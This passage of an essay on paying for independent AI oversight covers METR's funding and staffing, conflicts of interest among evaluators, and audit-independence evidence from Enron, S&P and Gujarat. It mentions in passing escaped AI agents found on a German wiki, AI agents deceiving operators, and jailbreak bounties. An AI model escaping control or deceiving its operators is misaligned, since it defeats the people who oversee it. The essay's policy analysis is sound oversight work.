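Searching the open web is much cheaper. The four researchers who found the German wiki published about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. If they had worked full-time for those six weeks, their time would have cost about $130,000 at the bottom of METR's salary range. The Swarmchasers volunteers, who traced Tencent's agents, were unpaid. Unpaid work is easy to start, but volunteers have to fit it around their jobs, which makes it hard to sustain.

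Some tests cost far more than either kind of work. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

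Investigators who hold developers' secrets also have to pay for security. Thieves stole one of METR's access keys and used about $600,000 of AI credits over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. A developer had donated the credits, so METR lost no cash, and it found no evidence that the thieves had reached sensitive information. Separately, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished evaluation data. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) points out that a stranger had to report the bug, so METR has needed outside investigators too.

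### Hiring against the developers

METR wants to hire people who could otherwise work for the companies it examines. In an undated fundraising post, METR's founder Beth Barnes, writing as elizabethbarnes, said that money partly limited recruitment because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

By August 2026 money was no longer the main problem. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. If all 35 people then on its staff earned the middle of the advertised research range, salaries would total about $14 million a year, and the commitments would cover five years of pay at that size. Barnes said that METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough qualified people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Barnes would like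 the team to be many times larger.

METR has since advertised a computer forensics job at $402,048 to $578,583. Ottenheimer mocks the salary, but someone who can reconstruct a break-in by hundreds of AI agents has other well-paid options. Most volunteer groups and small nonprofits could not match that salary. They can partly avoid competing for such people by working on public evidence, which requires patience and knowledge of the web more than experience training large models.

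### Who can withdraw the money?

The sources of money differ in who can stop paying and in what they are likely to neglect.

| Source | Example | Who can withdraw it | What it tends to leave unstudied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' fees | OpenAI's offer to pay the assessors it invites | The developer | Questions the developer would prefer not to ask |
| Developers' credits | The free model use that METR receives | The developer | Large studies of models from companies that refuse to help |
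| Foundations | METR's grants from Pew and others | The foundation's trustees or main donor | Subjects outside the funder's interests |
| Governments | METR's contract with the European AI Office | Ministers, officials or legislators | Failures in the government's own use of AI |
| Reader donations and training fees | Bellingcat | Many people, each with a small share | Slow technical work that makes a dull story |
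| Bounties | OpenAI's rewards for jailbreaks | The company offering the reward | Problems the company hasn't listed, and searches that find nothing |
| A levy on developers | None yet for independent AI investigation, only proposals | Legislators, or the body that distributes it | Depends on the body's remit |

METR draws on many donors, which reduces its dependence on any one of them. Its funding page lists foundations such as Pew and Packard, several individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, along with a small contract from the European AI Office. METR now refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its earlier policy, described in Barnes' post, accepted them if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding.

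METR still has indirect ties to Anthropic, which it now assesses. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This doesn't show that either has influenced METR's findings, and METR's broad list of donors makes that less likely. But readers should know about the investments when judging METR's work on Anthropic.

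Smaller groups may have less choice. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, argues that much AI safety money reaches the same few organisations through different intermediaries. Even the US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme with Open Philanthropy, then the field's dominant private funder. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.5 million to METR's predecessor in 2022. METR later moved away from Open Philanthropy funding, but it still needed developers' permission to test unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios of the developers that "you have to stay on their good side".

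Government money can come with a narrow remit. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, works through voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. Tech Policy Press argues that this focus leaves out public concerns such as privacy and the reliability of information. Governments can also withdraw money they have already awarded, as the National Science Foundation did in April 2025 when it cancelled many grants, including some for research on misinformation.

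Bellingcat combines grants with reader donations and fees for training workshops. No single reader can threaten the group by withdrawing a donation. The workshops also teach other people its methods, which may produce more investigators. Workshop fees suit well-known groups better, because few people will pay to learn from investigators they have never heard of.

Bounties let an unknown researcher earn money without applying for a grant. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A bounty like this can help a company find a weakness it wants to fix, but it would not have paid anyone to look for OpenAI's agents on old wikis.

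### The end of the Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory began in 2019 with $5 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of the advertising website Craigslist. In December 2023 it published David Thiel's findings on LAION-5B.

The group had also studied false claims about American elections and reported some of them to social media companies. Republicans in Congress accused it of helping the government censor people and demanded its documents, and conservative activists sued Stanford and some of the researchers. In June 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the group down. The group's founder, Alex Stamos, had already stepped back. Stanford had not renewed research manager Renée DiResta's contract and had told other staff to look for jobs. The legal defence had reportedly cost the university millions of dollars.

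Stanford denied that it was dismantling the group because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants were running out and the work on child safety would continue. Outside pressure and expiring grants may each be part of the explanation, since donors and universities are likely to be more cautious about a group that attracts lawsuits and subpoenas.

The dispute was about elections, but it damaged a group that had just made an important discovery about AI training data. A funder who wants to protect an investigative group should therefore pay for its running costs and a legal reserve, as well as specific projects. The group also needs to know in advance whether its host will defend it, because a university can close a research centre that still has willing donors.

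### Developers let more evaluators in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI, whose more limited pilot followed in November. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving METR this access and was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave the six employees equipment and a place to work.

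Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The standard is sensible, but Accenture fits it awkwardly because it partners commercially with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, though the team that sells Claude may have something to lose from a harsh evaluation.

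The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

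That table is good practice because it lets readers see how much they have to take on trust. Here they have to trust METR a great deal, because outsiders can't check its reasoning against most of the best evidence. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, some of whom share a research centre with METR. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the standards of financial auditing.

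The point about authority is the strongest of these. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't send them home. The social ties are also a problem, though a strict rule against them would currently exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Publishing the ties and having a second, unconnected team check the conclusions would be a reasonable compromise while the field is so small.

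Other critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for evaluators working inside the two companies. Huo (2026), covering the expansion for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of testing as well as the evaluators' independence.

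Google tried a different arrangement with AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. AVERI tested Google's Gemini model inside a secure computing system that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's internal settings from AVERI. This stopped Google from preparing for the questions, and AVERI alone marked the answers. But according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and neither published a safety score. This limits how useful the independent marking is to the public.

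### When the client pays the inspector

A commentary in Fortune (2026) supported the proposed FRONTIER Act because the act would create a market for independent verification. Financial auditors and credit rating agencies already work in such markets, where the client usually chooses and pays them.

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt the following year. Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created a public board to inspect auditors, funded by a compulsory fee on listed companies. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, but the auditors now have to satisfy the board as well as the client.

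Enron is only one case, and plenty of client-paid audits are honest. A change at the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) is a better test of whether it matters who pays. S&P charged investors until 1974, when it began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, as Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings before the change, but the difference disappeared afterward. S&P raised its ratings mainly where it had the most to gain, such as on bonds that would bring in higher fees.

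Something else that changed at S&P in 1974 might have contributed, since this was not a randomised experiment. But the comparison with Moody's rules out general changes in the bond market, and the fees follow the pattern one would expect if payment were the cause.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly report from a private environmental auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

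The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, so a plant couldn't punish an honest report by withholding payment.
- Engineers made surprise return visits to some plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, a step called back-checking.
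- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

The other plants kept the old system, and the engineers measured pollution there too. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which would be unlikely if they were all honest.

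Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the experiment merely attracted more honest auditors.

The plants then polluted less. At the end of the experiment, the researchers measured emissions themselves and found that they were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. This was a modest average fall compared with how much readings typically vary. Most of it came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity or order it to close.

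### What carries over to AI?

The Gujarat results strongly support having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor. They also support checking the auditors' work. An AI audit could include a back-check, in which a second team re-marks a random sample of transcripts or repeats some of the tests without seeing the first team's results. The first team would be more careful if it knew this might happen, and part of its pay could depend on how closely the two teams' results agreed.

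However, the experiment tested the four changes together, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks. A developer that adopted only the cheapest change couldn't cite the experiment as proof that its audits were reliable.

Random assignment would also be harder with AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many qualified auditors, while only a few companies build the most advanced models and few outsiders can examine them properly. Assigning one of three auditors at random is better than letting the developer choose, but each auditor would soon expect to be assigned the same developer again. Some assignments would waste scarce expertise, such as sending a specialist in biological weapons to investigate escaped AI agents.

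Another difference is that Gujarat's auditors knew what to measure and what the legal limit was. An engineer could repeat a measurement at the same chimney a few weeks later. There is no equivalent limit for how often an AI agent may deceive its operator, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the second team arrives. Back-checking can catch an auditor's wrong measurement, but not a failure that neither team thought to look for. Auditors working on assignment would probably not have looked at the German wiki.

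Finally, the auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could punish a plant. Honest reports might change a developer's behaviour much less if nobody had the power to act on them.

### How a levy could work

Under a levy, developers would pay a compulsory charge into a central pool like the one in Gujarat, and a neutral body would choose and pay the investigators. No such fund yet exists for independent AI investigation. The American fee that supports the board overseeing auditors and a charge under the EU's Digital Services Act are partial models. The European Commission can charge the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to cover the cost of supervising them, but that money pays for the Commission's own work, not for outside researchers.

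The charge should follow a fixed formula, based for example on revenue or the computing power used for training, so that a developer can't cut its payment after an embarrassing report. The law should state the formula clearly, because companies will challenge it. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal document.

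Whoever appoints the neutral body's board could still put pressure on it. If developers held several seats, they could steer money towards harmless subjects, and a government could do the same to protect its own AI projects. Fixed terms for board members would help, as would publishing rejected applications. The body should also stay out of editorial decisions once it has made a grant.

The cost would be small for the companies. Suppose five developers each paid $5 million a year, and a thorough audit of each cost $4 million. The audits would use $20 million, and the remaining $5 million would pay for nearly 40 searches on the scale of the one that found the German wiki.

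Those smaller grants should not require a promised result. Most searches of old websites will find nothing, and a funder that paid only for discoveries would encourage investigators to exaggerate weak evidence. It could instead pay for a stated amount of searching and require each group to publish where it looked, including where it found no agents. It should also accept short applications from people without an institution, since a volunteer with a promising lead may not have time to write a long proposal before the web pages disappear.
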